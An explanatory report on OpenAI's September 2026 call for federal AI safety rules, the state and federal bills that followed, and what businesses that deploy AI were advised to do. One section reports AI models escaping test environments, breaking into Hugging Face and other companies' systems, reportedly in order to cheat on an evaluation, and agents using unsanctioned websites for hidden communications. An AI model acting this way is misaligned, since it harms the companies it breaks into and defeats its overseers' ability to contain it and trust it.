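# How businesses that use AI were advised to respond to the September 2026 push for mandatory US safety rules

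## OpenAI's call for mandatory AI safety rules and whom they would bind

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called on the US Congress to pass binding national safety rules for the most capable AI systems. The United States had no federal law of that kind. A few states had their own laws, but otherwise the leading AI companies largely set their own rules. In a blog post, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, urged Congress to act before its scheduled December adjournment. Within days the trade press, and later law firms, were advising the much larger group of businesses that buy and use AI on how to prepare.

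Most businesses that use AI would have no duties under the rules OpenAI wants. The rules would affect a bank or a retailer mainly through its suppliers. How much preparation is justified depends on exactly who would have duties and how likely Congress was to impose them.

### Developers, vendors and deployers

A furniture retailer might buy a customer-service assistant for its website from a software company that built the product on an OpenAI model. In this example, OpenAI is the developer because it trained the model and makes it available. The retailer is the deployer, a business that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its customers without having trained the underlying model. The software company is a vendor, meaning any company that sells AI to a deployer, whether it trained the model or built a product on someone else's. If the retailer bought access directly from OpenAI,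 OpenAI would be both developer and vendor.

A retailer's AI assistant may run on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Laws define frontier models either by the amount of computing used to train them or by what they can do. The assistant may be a simple chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. It is an AI agent if it can look up an order, issue a refund and rebook a delivery through the retailer's software with limited human direction.

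A new law can affect the retailer directly, for example by requiring it to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. A law that binds the developer can also affect the retailer indirectly, through a new disclosure, a changed contract term, or a model that is released late or withdrawn. For a company that only buys AI, almost all the effects of OpenAI's federal proposal would be indirect.

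### What OpenAI asked for

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) made four commitments for OpenAI. It would work with Congress on mandatory, capability-based regulation, in which duties depend on what a model can do, not on which industry uses it. Until Congress acted, it would keep supporting state laws, starting with four California bills. It would develop voluntary standards with other frontier labs, with or without government support. It would also press for compatible international approaches, including on when development should slow or stop.

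Under the federal part of the proposal, developers would face common testing requirements, independent assessment by a qualified body they do not control, stronger cybersecurity requirements and clear rules on reporting incidents. Lehane also called for greater national preparedness and shared measures of progress toward "recursive self-improvement", the point at which AI systems independently drive the creation of ever more capable successors. He wrote that this is not happening today and that OpenAI should not pursue it until it can do so safely. But he also reported that AI agents can already do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days, and he gave that acceleration as the reason voluntary commitments no longer suffice.

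Lehane said frontier duties should fall on "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems", and not on startups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. The furniture retailer would be even further outside the rules' scope, as would its software supplier, as long as the supplier builds on someone else's model.

Under this proposal, a bank that buys AI would therefore not have to publish a federal safety framework or commission a model audit. But an assessment before release might delay a model the bank was waiting for, and incident reports might tell it about a failure in a system it relies on. Lehane also wants developers to promptly notify affected parties in writing when a model, during development or evaluation, gets past another organization's security controls without authorization and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected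 systems or confidential information. The affected party is whoever owns the systems, so a bank could receive such a notice about a model it had never bought.

The largest practical risk to businesses that use AI is probably OpenAI's commitment to slow or stop work on some systems. Lehane wrote that OpenAI will halt the development or deployment of systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, and he wants governments to set shared standards for when to do so. A halt could affect a retailer whose refund agent depends on one particular model, whether a regulator or OpenAI made the decision.

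### Why the call came in September

OpenAI had safety problems with its own models in the months before the post. In July, two of them escaped a secure testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI later said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and the company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger controls.

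Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had similar trouble. In July it revealed that Claude models undergoing security tests had broken into three companies' systems, and it disclosed a fourth case on the day of Lehane's post. The Reuters report *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) adds that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned communications. The agents had also taken over a German website in the spring, and company officials had known about the takeover for weeks without disclosing it.

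The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the companies Anthropic named show that capable agents can act outside the limits their operators set, and that a developer may know about an incident for some time before anyone else does. That possible delay is more directly relevant to businesses that buy AI, because they depend on their vendors to tell them about incidents. The break-ins happened during the developers' own tests, so they do not show that a retailer's customer-service assistant is likely to do the same.

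According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Lehane cited Astra's capabilities, the early evidence of faster AI research, and an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", but he did not mention the resignation. A week after the post, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and others in a letter to Senate leaders that cited the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" (ARI, 2026).

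OpenAI's position had been changing before September 2026. In 2025 it lobbied against SB 53, California's frontier safety law. In July 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) praised California, New York and Illinois for passing similar laws that could add up to a national standard, an approach Lehane calls "reverse federalism", but warned against "policy creep" and a patchwork of state rules. In August, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. By September Lehane was endorsing bills, some of which OpenAI had not previously supported, and he attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. As commercial background, Shah notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

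### The objection that such rules favor incumbents

Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter requirements could become a regulatory "moat" around established developers. He was commenting on OpenAI's August request to California, but the same reasoning applies to a federal law. A newcomer has to add safety staff, monitoring technology and review committees, which cost money and slow development, while a large laboratory already has much of this. OpenAI itself told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often cannot. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, was also wary, remarking that a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular form of it.

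OpenAI mainly replies that startups would have no compliance costs if the duties applied only to a handful of laboratories, the limit described above. Lehane also argued that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because frontier laboratories now largely write their own rules.

The exemption is a good answer for companies far from the frontier. SB 53 works roughly this way, with its main duties starting at $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption is a weaker answer for companies just behind the leaders, which would face the full cost once they crossed the threshold and have less income to pay for it. That cost is real, since OpenAI has said its own new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kimura accepted that the rules could both help OpenAI and be necessary.

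The argument also matters to companies that deploy AI, because if fewer companies can afford to sell frontier models, a bank, for example, has fewer suppliers to switch to and less leverage over price and terms. Neither Kimura nor Lehane estimates the size of this effect, which would take years to appear.

The coalition behind the letter to the Senate is worried instead about who writes the standards. It wants the government, not AI companies, to set them, and it wants independent audits to be mandatory. It also wants Congress to leave states free to adopt stricter rules.

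### What became of the four California bills

All four bills had passed the California legislature when Lehane endorsed them. Newsom signed two of them on 9 September, according to Shah, or 8 September, according to Stanciuc. These were SB 813, on independent organizations that assess AI risks, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. Both concern the people who check AI systems, so they matter to a bank or retailer mainly because they may lead to better evidence about the AI systems it buys.

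The other two bills were still awaiting Newsom's decision that day, and California's constitution gave him until 30 September to sign or veto them. AB 1864 would require gene-synthesis providers and makers of benchtop synthesis equipment to screen according to federal standards, so it would not affect an ordinary buyer of AI. SB 1119 covers companion chatbots that children and teenagers use, and it could affect a consumer business that offers one. Such a business should check the outcome in the state's official bill record, because coverage from early September predates the decision.

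### Where Congress stood in early December

Congress had many proposals, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published six days after Lehane's post, found that no bill had a critical mass of support. President Donald Trump called the issue a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

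The most developed House proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with colleagues on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that depend on the developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting. The bill's scope is close to that of OpenAI's proposal, and a co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, used the same phrase, "the handful of companies". In the launch release from the Office of Rep. Trahan, Congresswoman Houchin cited the July incident, an escape from a testing environment that week, as the sort of event that should not be kept secret. A month later Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam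 wanted to add language on containing models and to hold a committee vote in September.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were working on a bill but had not released its text. White cited a report in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that the draft could require companies to get government approval before launching certain models. Stan (2026) wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators also wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies.

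Two more proposals followed. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) covers the principles that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released in October. On 19 November, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced an outline for a bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

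| Proposal | Main provision | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Risk frameworks, audits and incident reports from the largest developers | House committee review, September |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Possible government approval before some models launch | Negotiation, September |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department program to test advanced AI | No floor action by mid-September |
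| Lieu–Moran bill | A "kill switch" for powerful models | No floor action by mid-September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | A pause on the most advanced development and a new federal agency | Announced by mid-September |
| Cantwell framework | Federal role in testing | Principles, October |
| Jacobs–Maloy–Beyer outline | Broad AI safety legislation | Outline, November |

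The November midterms, in which Democrats won both chambers, changed the prospects for mandatory rules more than any of these texts did. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), counted 256 House seats for Democrats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44. It expects a sharp rise in AI legislation once the new Congress meets in January. It also expects lawmakers to scrutinize deployers as well as frontier developers, which they can do without passing a bill. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, was more guarded, writing on 7 December that the result could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

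That caution seems right. In early December there was still no federal law on frontier AI, and little sign that Congress would pass one in the weeks before it adjourned. Bills lapse if they haven't passed when a Congress ends, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it in 2027. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats will be short of the 60 Senate votes usually needed to advance a contested bill, and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. A federal law in the next two years will therefore probably need Republican votes and Trump's consent.

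For a business that only buys AI, the most important part of any such law is the preemption clause, which determines whether federal law displaces state law on the same matter. State laws can bind deployers directly. The FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, its sponsors narrowed that clause before introduction to the catastrophic risks the bill covers, and left state authority over privacy, consumer protection and child safety intact. The Senate draft, as Stan described it, would override state AI laws. A bank's or retailer's existing state duties would mostly stay in place under the FRONTIER Act, but some might disappear under the Senate draft.

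## The advice to act before Congress does

The most direct advice to businesses that buy AI came on 11 September, two days after Lehane's post. In TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026), the reporter Esther Shittu wrote that these businesses should police themselves instead of waiting for the mandatory rules OpenAI wanted. Lauren Kornutick, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Gartner, explained what to do. Kashyap Kompella, founder of RPA2AI Research, and Michael Bennett, who is responsible for AI strategy at the University of Illinois Chicago, explained why AI companies were unlikely to restrain themselves.

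The advice is mostly good, but OpenAI's proposal is a weak reason to follow it. State laws and dependence on vendors are stronger reasons, and both would remain if Congress did nothing.

### What Kornutick recommended

Kornutick's main recommendation was to build safety into risk tiers, which group a business's AI uses by the harm they could do. The furniture retailer would put tighter controls on an agent that issues refunds than on a chatbot that gives opening hours. She said a business can add such controls while regulators catch up, because legislators take time to agree on how to act.

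She also suggested that businesses adopt some of the requirements states are beginning to enact, such as independent assessment, which a business could make part of its procurement. Before signing a contract, a bank might ask a vendor what a qualified outside body found when it examined the model.

Kornutick thought regulation helps but is often not enough, so she advised businesses to ask what they use frontier models for, whether every use needs one, and where those models bring the most value. A chatbot that gives opening hours could probably run on a smaller, cheaper model. She said companies that can lobby should work with legislators and raise concerns directly with model providers. But she wanted them to take care of what they can control, which is their own governance of AI, data and cybersecurity.

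Other writers were still giving the same general advice in late November. Tierney (2026), for example, argued in *AI regulation is still evolving. Governance cannot wait* that good governance starts before the rules are clear.

### Why vendors were unlikely to hold back

Kompella said that AI capabilities are improving faster than institutions can understand and govern them. He saw a structural problem behind Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Competition, he said, gives the leading companies a reason to keep advancing AI even when some of their researchers think the risks are becoming very serious. He therefore did not think that asking vendors to regulate themselves or stop voluntarily was the answer. Bennett said that the United States and China each see winning the AI race as existential, so neither feels able to slow down.

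Within three weeks there was some evidence against them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow frontier development, and White reported that several companies, including OpenAI and xAI, backed the proposal. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and create board committees to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text left open turning these steps into law later.

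The companies were evidently more willing to accept outside checks than Kompella's remarks suggested. But they can endorse a slowdown without giving up much, and none of those three steps requires a company to slow down. The accord also does little for a bank that buys AI. The auditors' reports go to the developer's board, so the bank still has to ask its vendor for evidence.

The advice recommends self-policing to deployers while saying that it fails for developers. The two cases differ partly in who bears the harm from mistakes. A retailer whose agent issues a thousand wrong refunds loses its own money, so it has a reason to restrain the agent even without a law. A developer racing its rivals puts much of the risk on other people. The contrast is weaker for a lender whose scoring tool wrongly rejects applicants, because the lender may never notice the loss. Self-policing is least reliable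 in such cases, and legal duties matter more.

### Four premises behind acting early

Kornutick's advice was practical, and she did not set it out as a formal argument. The case for following it now depends on four premises:

1. Congress legislates slowly.
2. Businesses that use AI already face legal and practical risks.
3. State laws show roughly what federal rules will contain.
4. The recommended steps are worth taking whatever passes.

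Events in autumn 2026 support the claim about Congress. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that on the day of the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation. Control Risks' *Plan for the trajectory, not the result* described this Congress as on track to pass fewer laws than any in modern history. A shock can speed lawmakers up. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relayed a report that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive for the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar negotiations, but those talks had not led to a law by early December.

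States have moved faster than Congress. Connecticut legislators held a committee hearing on SB 5, a broad AI bill, on 4 March 2026. By 7 May the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, was asking Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

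In *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, Bracy expects much closer congressional oversight once Democrats control the committees, as WilmerHale does. In *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, Franzen (2026) advised businesses to expect to explain how their AI deployments work, who benefits and what happens when the technology fails. A company that waits for a federal statute before preparing could therefore be late for both a state deadline and a congressional inquiry.

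The risk a business already faces depends on how it uses AI. ISACA, a professional association, warned in *Four emerging AI risk areas for digital trust professionals in 2026* that the risks have already arrived and that plaintiffs' lawyers are paying attention sooner than companies expected. The warning is general and includes no count of lawsuits. A Colorado law on automated decision-making is firmer evidence, because it will put duties on deployers from 1 January 2027.

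Two manufacturers in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Small Businesses Take AI Wins to Capitol Hill* (2026) show how much risk varies between uses. The co-president of Wyoming Machine used AI to turn a scanned shipping document into a spreadsheet, a task that would have taken about an hour by hand. Alloy Precision Technologies uses AI in every department, including for recruitment. An error in the spreadsheet might delay a shipment, while an error in recruitment could deprive an applicant of a job and lead to a legal claim. The second premise is true of recruitment but hardly true of the shipping document, which is a good argument for sorting uses by risk before spending money on controls.

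The third premise, that state laws preview federal ones, is only half right. OpenAI's "reverse federalism" depends on it. CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy* lists what OpenAI wants from state laws: risk assessment, transparency, incident reporting and cybersecurity. These overlap with the FRONTIER Act, but they are duties on developers. A bank can infer from them roughly what documents its vendors will have to produce, but almost nothing about what it might have to do itself. Colorado's duties on deployers have no obvious counterpart in the FRONTIER Act.

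A federal law could also require less than state laws do. In March the White House published a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and any law will probably need Trump's signature.

The fourth premise holds best for basic internal work. A list of the company's AI uses, limits on what an agent can do and good security would reduce losses even if no law passed. The premise holds less well for independent assessment. Asking a vendor for an existing assessment costs very little, but commissioning a new one is expensive, and a small retailer cannot make a large developer cooperate. The premise fails for work that copies the details of a draft rule.

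### Rules that may never apply, or may change

The federal frontier bills would mostly not bind companies that only use AI, so a finance director could object to spending money on preparing for them. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). A furniture retailer would waste money writing the kind of catastrophic-risk framework that the bill would require of those developers.

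The narrow scope does, however, give businesses a reason to negotiate early for a contractual right to be told about incidents. John Bailey, an adviser to a new coalition of companies that use AI, told Mills (2026), in *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*, that AI companies have to report incidents to regulators but do not have to tell the businesses using their models. Those businesses still have to manage the risk. If no law gives a bank the right to hear about a failure in a model it relies on, the bank needs a contract that does, and it can negotiate one before Congress acts.

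The objection that early work may be wasted is stronger, and Colorado is a good test of it. The state's Department of Law published interim draft rules on 6 October for duties that start on 1 January. Crenshaw (2026) complained in the Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the final rules would not appear until shortly before that date. The Department had said that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses came into compliance. Crenshaw replied that this does not bind future enforcement, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties, or a grace period or staged dates.

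Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, made a similar complaint to the New York City Council on the Chamber's behalf. Tomkowitz argued that businesses cannot judge their duties or costs when the council has left the standards to later rulemaking. Broad definitions of terms such as "chatbot" could also bring routine customer-service software under the rules.

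In Colorado, a record of where personal data comes from is likely to remain useful even if the October draft changes. The draft would require a deployer to name its sources of personal data, including particular data brokers, schools and employers, while the Chamber wants to disclose only categories, such as "public records". A lender could write either kind of notice from such a record, but if it printed customer notices based on the draft, it might have to print them again.

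The record would also help with another draft rule. When a consumer asks for personal data that the lender does not hold, the lender would have fifteen days to list every third party that does. Crenshaw said this was more than a deployer could reasonably track in that time. If that is right, a lender that starts in January will find it even harder. The sensible order is to trace the data and vendors now and word the notices once the rules are final.

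The risk that a federal law will make state compliance work pointless has probably fallen. On 19 November Representative Trahan released a summary of the FRONTIER Act that changes its preemption clause to "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast notes that the full text is not out. A lender's duties in Colorado are more at risk from the Senate draft, or from the Justice Department task force that Trump ordered in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws.

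### Internal controls and public promises

Acting early risks more than wasted effort. In its alert of 17 November, WilmerHale advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that any commitment is consistent with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general and with their obligations under state and local law.

Suppose the furniture retailer adopts an internal control that requires an employee to approve any refund over $200 that its AI agent proposes. If the approval step fails for a week in December, the retailer has an operational problem. It finds the mistaken refunds, fixes the software and records what happened. It can also raise the limit to $300 the next month without telling anyone.

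Suppose the marketing team says on the website that a person reviews every refund decision the AI makes. That public promise was false from the first day, because nobody reviews refunds under $200, and the failure in December makes it worse. A regulator could treat the promise as deceptive, and a customer's lawyer could quote it. If the retailer has also written to a state attorney general that staff check only large refunds, that letter is proof that the website is wrong.

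The two statements probably came from different departments, which is how such conflicts usually start. *Congressional Investigations* (2026), a guide from another law firm, Morgan Lewis, advises companies to coordinate their legal, compliance, government relations and communications teams, and to treat consistent messaging as no less important than a substantive legal defense.

Most of Kornutick's advice is compatible with WilmerHale's warning, because a company can sort its risks into tiers, limit its agents and question its vendors without announcing any of it. Internal controls still carry some legal risk, because investigators can demand internal documents and a written policy that staff routinely ignore looks bad in a hearing. A company should therefore write down only the controls it intends to operate. It cannot always keep those controls private, since some laws require disclosure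 and business customers often ask for assurances in contracts. In those cases the retailer should describe what it does in narrow terms ("an employee approves refunds above a set amount") and have someone check the description whenever the process changes.

### What businesses that use AI asked for

Kornutick recommended lobbying only to companies with the capacity for it. The clearest example in autumn 2026 was America's AI Deployer Council, which launched on 19 November with seven members: FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had been trying since at least August to unite large companies around a common approach to AI risk, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (Almazora, 2026).

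In its open letter, the Council complains that corporate America has been left out of the conversation on AI policy. Besides the missing incident reports, Bailey raised a concern with Mills about "kill switches". If a developer or the government abruptly shut down a model to deal with a safety problem, companies that had built the model into critical systems could face new dangers. Both concerns are specific to deployers, and developers have little reason to raise them in Washington.

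When the Chamber's small-business members visited House and Senate offices that autumn, they instead asked for one national framework in place of 50 sets of state rules, and for policies that keep AI accessible to small firms. In a survey by the Chamber, which lobbies on the question, 78% of small businesses using AI predicted that limiting access would slow their growth, and 75% predicted it would hurt their bottom line.

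The request for one framework is milder than what the Chamber wanted a year earlier. In June 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and trade groups including the Meat Institute and the National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors backed a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI rules in a joint letter. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium in July.

Technology companies have also pressed for preemption. CCIA estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue its economist expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

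A retailer should check what a preemption clause covers before supporting it, since the FRONTIER Act's clause would barely affect the retailer's own duties. The Council's request for incident information would probably help the retailer more, even though it would add to the rules that others must follow.

Few companies can send executives to Washington, but commenting on a draft state rule costs much less and sometimes leads to changes. Crenshaw credited September comments for several changes in Colorado's October draft. The draft presumes that an AI tool influenced a decision about a person if an employee saw the tool's output and the decision agreed with it. Under the revised text, a business can rebut that presumption by showing that the employee independently reviewed substantial information. The Chamber still wanted the presumption removed.

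## Legal duties on businesses that use AI

A US business that used AI in December 2026 already had some legal duties, and several more were due to start on 1 January 2027. Colorado's AI law imposes duties directly on businesses that use AI and also affects them through their vendors. It will require an employer that scores job applicants with AI to explain a rejection to the applicant. It will also require the company that sells the scoring tool to document the tool's limitations, which helps the employer. California's SB 53 and other state laws on frontier AI affect that employer only indirectly.

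A business's direct duties depend mostly on what it uses AI for, not on how capable the model is. An employer that uses a fairly simple scoring tool can fall under Colorado's law, while a retailer that uses a frontier model to draft product descriptions has almost no AI-specific duties.

| Law | Which deployers, and when | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Most businesses, for unfair or deceptive conduct | In force | Usually an order first, then over $50,000 per breach of it |
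| Texas AI law | Anyone deploying AI in Texas, for a few intentional harms | 1 January 2026 | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Any organization whose AI tool influences decisions on jobs, credit, housing and similar matters | 1 January 2027 | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| California decision-making rules | Larger businesses whose AI replaces human judgment in such decisions | 1 January 2027 | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |
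| California SB 243 and SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots | SB 243: 1 January 2026. SB 1119: 1 January 2027 by default | SB 243: actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Deployers in the EU, or whose AI output people use there | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

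### Colorado's law on decisions about people

Colorado's first AI law, from 2024, never took effect. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, its start date was postponed from February to June 2026, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The 2024 law would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI to use reasonable care. The replacement mostly requires them to give people information and a way to challenge a decision.

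Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines a deployer as anyone doing business in the state who uses automated decision-making technology to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The technology can be any tool that processes personal data and produces a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output about a person. Consequential decisions concern education, employment, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services.

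Suppose the furniture retailer hires warehouse staff in Denver with software that scores each applicant out of 100. The retailer must give notice that it uses such a tool before the score affects anyone, and a prominent link on the application page is enough. If it rejects an applicant partly because of the score, it must send a plain explanation of the decision and the tool's role in it within thirty days, with instructions for finding out more. The applicant can then ask to correct inaccurate data and have a person reconsider the decision, as far as that is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and have the authority to overturn the result. The retailer must also keep records for three years.

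Refunds, which the retailer's customer-service assistant handles, are not among the law's listed subjects. The law also exempts chatbots that only answer questions or make recommendations, if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids that use. The retailer should check that its vendor has such a policy.

Some industries have partial exemptions. A lender can put the required information in the notice it must already send under federal credit law. Health-care organizations subject to the federal privacy law HIPAA are mostly exempt, except as employers.

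Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce SB 26-189. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a business sixty days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the business acted knowingly or repeatedly. The law makes each violation a deceptive trade practice, for which Colorado's consumer protection act allows penalties of up to $20,000 per consumer affected. A retailer that sent no explanations to 100 rejected applicants could in theory owe $2 million, though it would normally get sixty days to send them first.

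The most important unsettled term is "materially influence". To meet it, an AI output must be more than a trivial factor in a decision and must affect the outcome. The attorney general's August draft rules offered two definitions of a trivial factor. The second would exempt outputs that were not a substantial factor in the decision, and Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, judged that it would make the law easier for businesses to avoid. Crenshaw reports that the October draft adopted this definition.

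The October draft also kept the presumption that a tool influenced any decision matching its output. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because it applies even to a trained recruiter who reached the same conclusion independently. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules instead. The presumption seems reasonable, since only the employer has evidence of how its recruiter decided, but it means the recruiter should write down the reasons at the time.

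The explanations may take more work than the notices. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a business cannot cite only "internal standards or policies" as a reason, but it can cite "credit score and length of employment". In one of the draft's examples, a landlord who charges a larger deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100 has to disclose the score and the data behind it. Crenshaw warns that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a fraud or credit model operates. That concern is fair for fraud models but much weaker for a tenant's deposit, and the statute already protects trade secrets and fraud-prevention programs.

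A business can't wait for these arguments to end because, as Byte Back points out, the notices, explanations and review rights are in the statute and take effect on 1 January whether or not the rules are final.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California's rules, issued under its consumer privacy act, cover many of the same decisions as Colorado's law but fewer businesses. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only to companies that meet at least one of the act's three thresholds: roughly $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's law has no size threshold and also covers nonprofits.

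California and Colorado differ even more on when their rules apply. California's rules apply only when a system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter knows how to interpret the retailer's score, reviews it with the other relevant information and has the authority to decide otherwise, California doesn't regulate the tool as automated decision-making. The rules do apply if the software automatically rejects everyone who scores below 50. In Colorado, the same recruiter's involvement only helps the retailer argue that the score had little influence on the decision.

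Businesses covered by California's rules must do more before the decision. Their notice must explain what personal information affects the output, how the business uses it, and what happens to people who opt out. The business must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. An exception covers tools used solely to assess whether someone can do a job or a course, as long as the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate. People can also ask how the system reached its result. Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026) adds that the business must assess the privacy risks before using such a system and respond to opt-out requests within fifteen days.

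Colorado's law probably matters more to a bank than California's privacy act, which exempts much of the data that federal financial-privacy law covers. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's law covers several kinds of data that California's rules leave out, and predicts that the Colorado rules will therefore shape AI policy more generally.

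### Texas and the Federal Trade Commission

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act covers anyone who develops or deploys AI in the state, but it mainly prohibits intentional abuses. A business may not deploy AI in order to incite self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, or produce child sexual abuse material. If a lending tool rejects more applicants from one group, that alone does not prove intent to discriminate. Private employers and retailers have no general duty to tell people that they use AI, but health-care providers do.

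The Texas attorney general enforces the act and must give a business sixty days to fix a violation. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the business could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. A company has a defense if it finds its own violation through testing, or through an internal review while following a recognized risk framework such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For most deployers, this is mainly a reason to keep test records.

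The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has older and wider powers. Section 5 of its founding act prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them, and unfair if it causes substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Neither test is specific to AI. Banking regulators enforce the same prohibition against banks.

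In 2023 the FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used vendors' facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters without testing its accuracy, and that employees had confronted innocent customers. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years, so the main consequence of a first case for a deployer can be losing the tool.

Alston & Bird found that by mid-2026, recent FTC enforcement was focusing on AI companies that made misleading claims. Under that approach, a retailer that exaggerates how much humans review its refunds is more likely to face enforcement than one whose AI assistant is merely unhelpful.

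### Chatbots and personalized prices

Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required disclosures and safety protocols for companion chatbots, which simulate a human relationship over many conversations. Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243* explains that anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The law also requires annual reports starting in July 2027.

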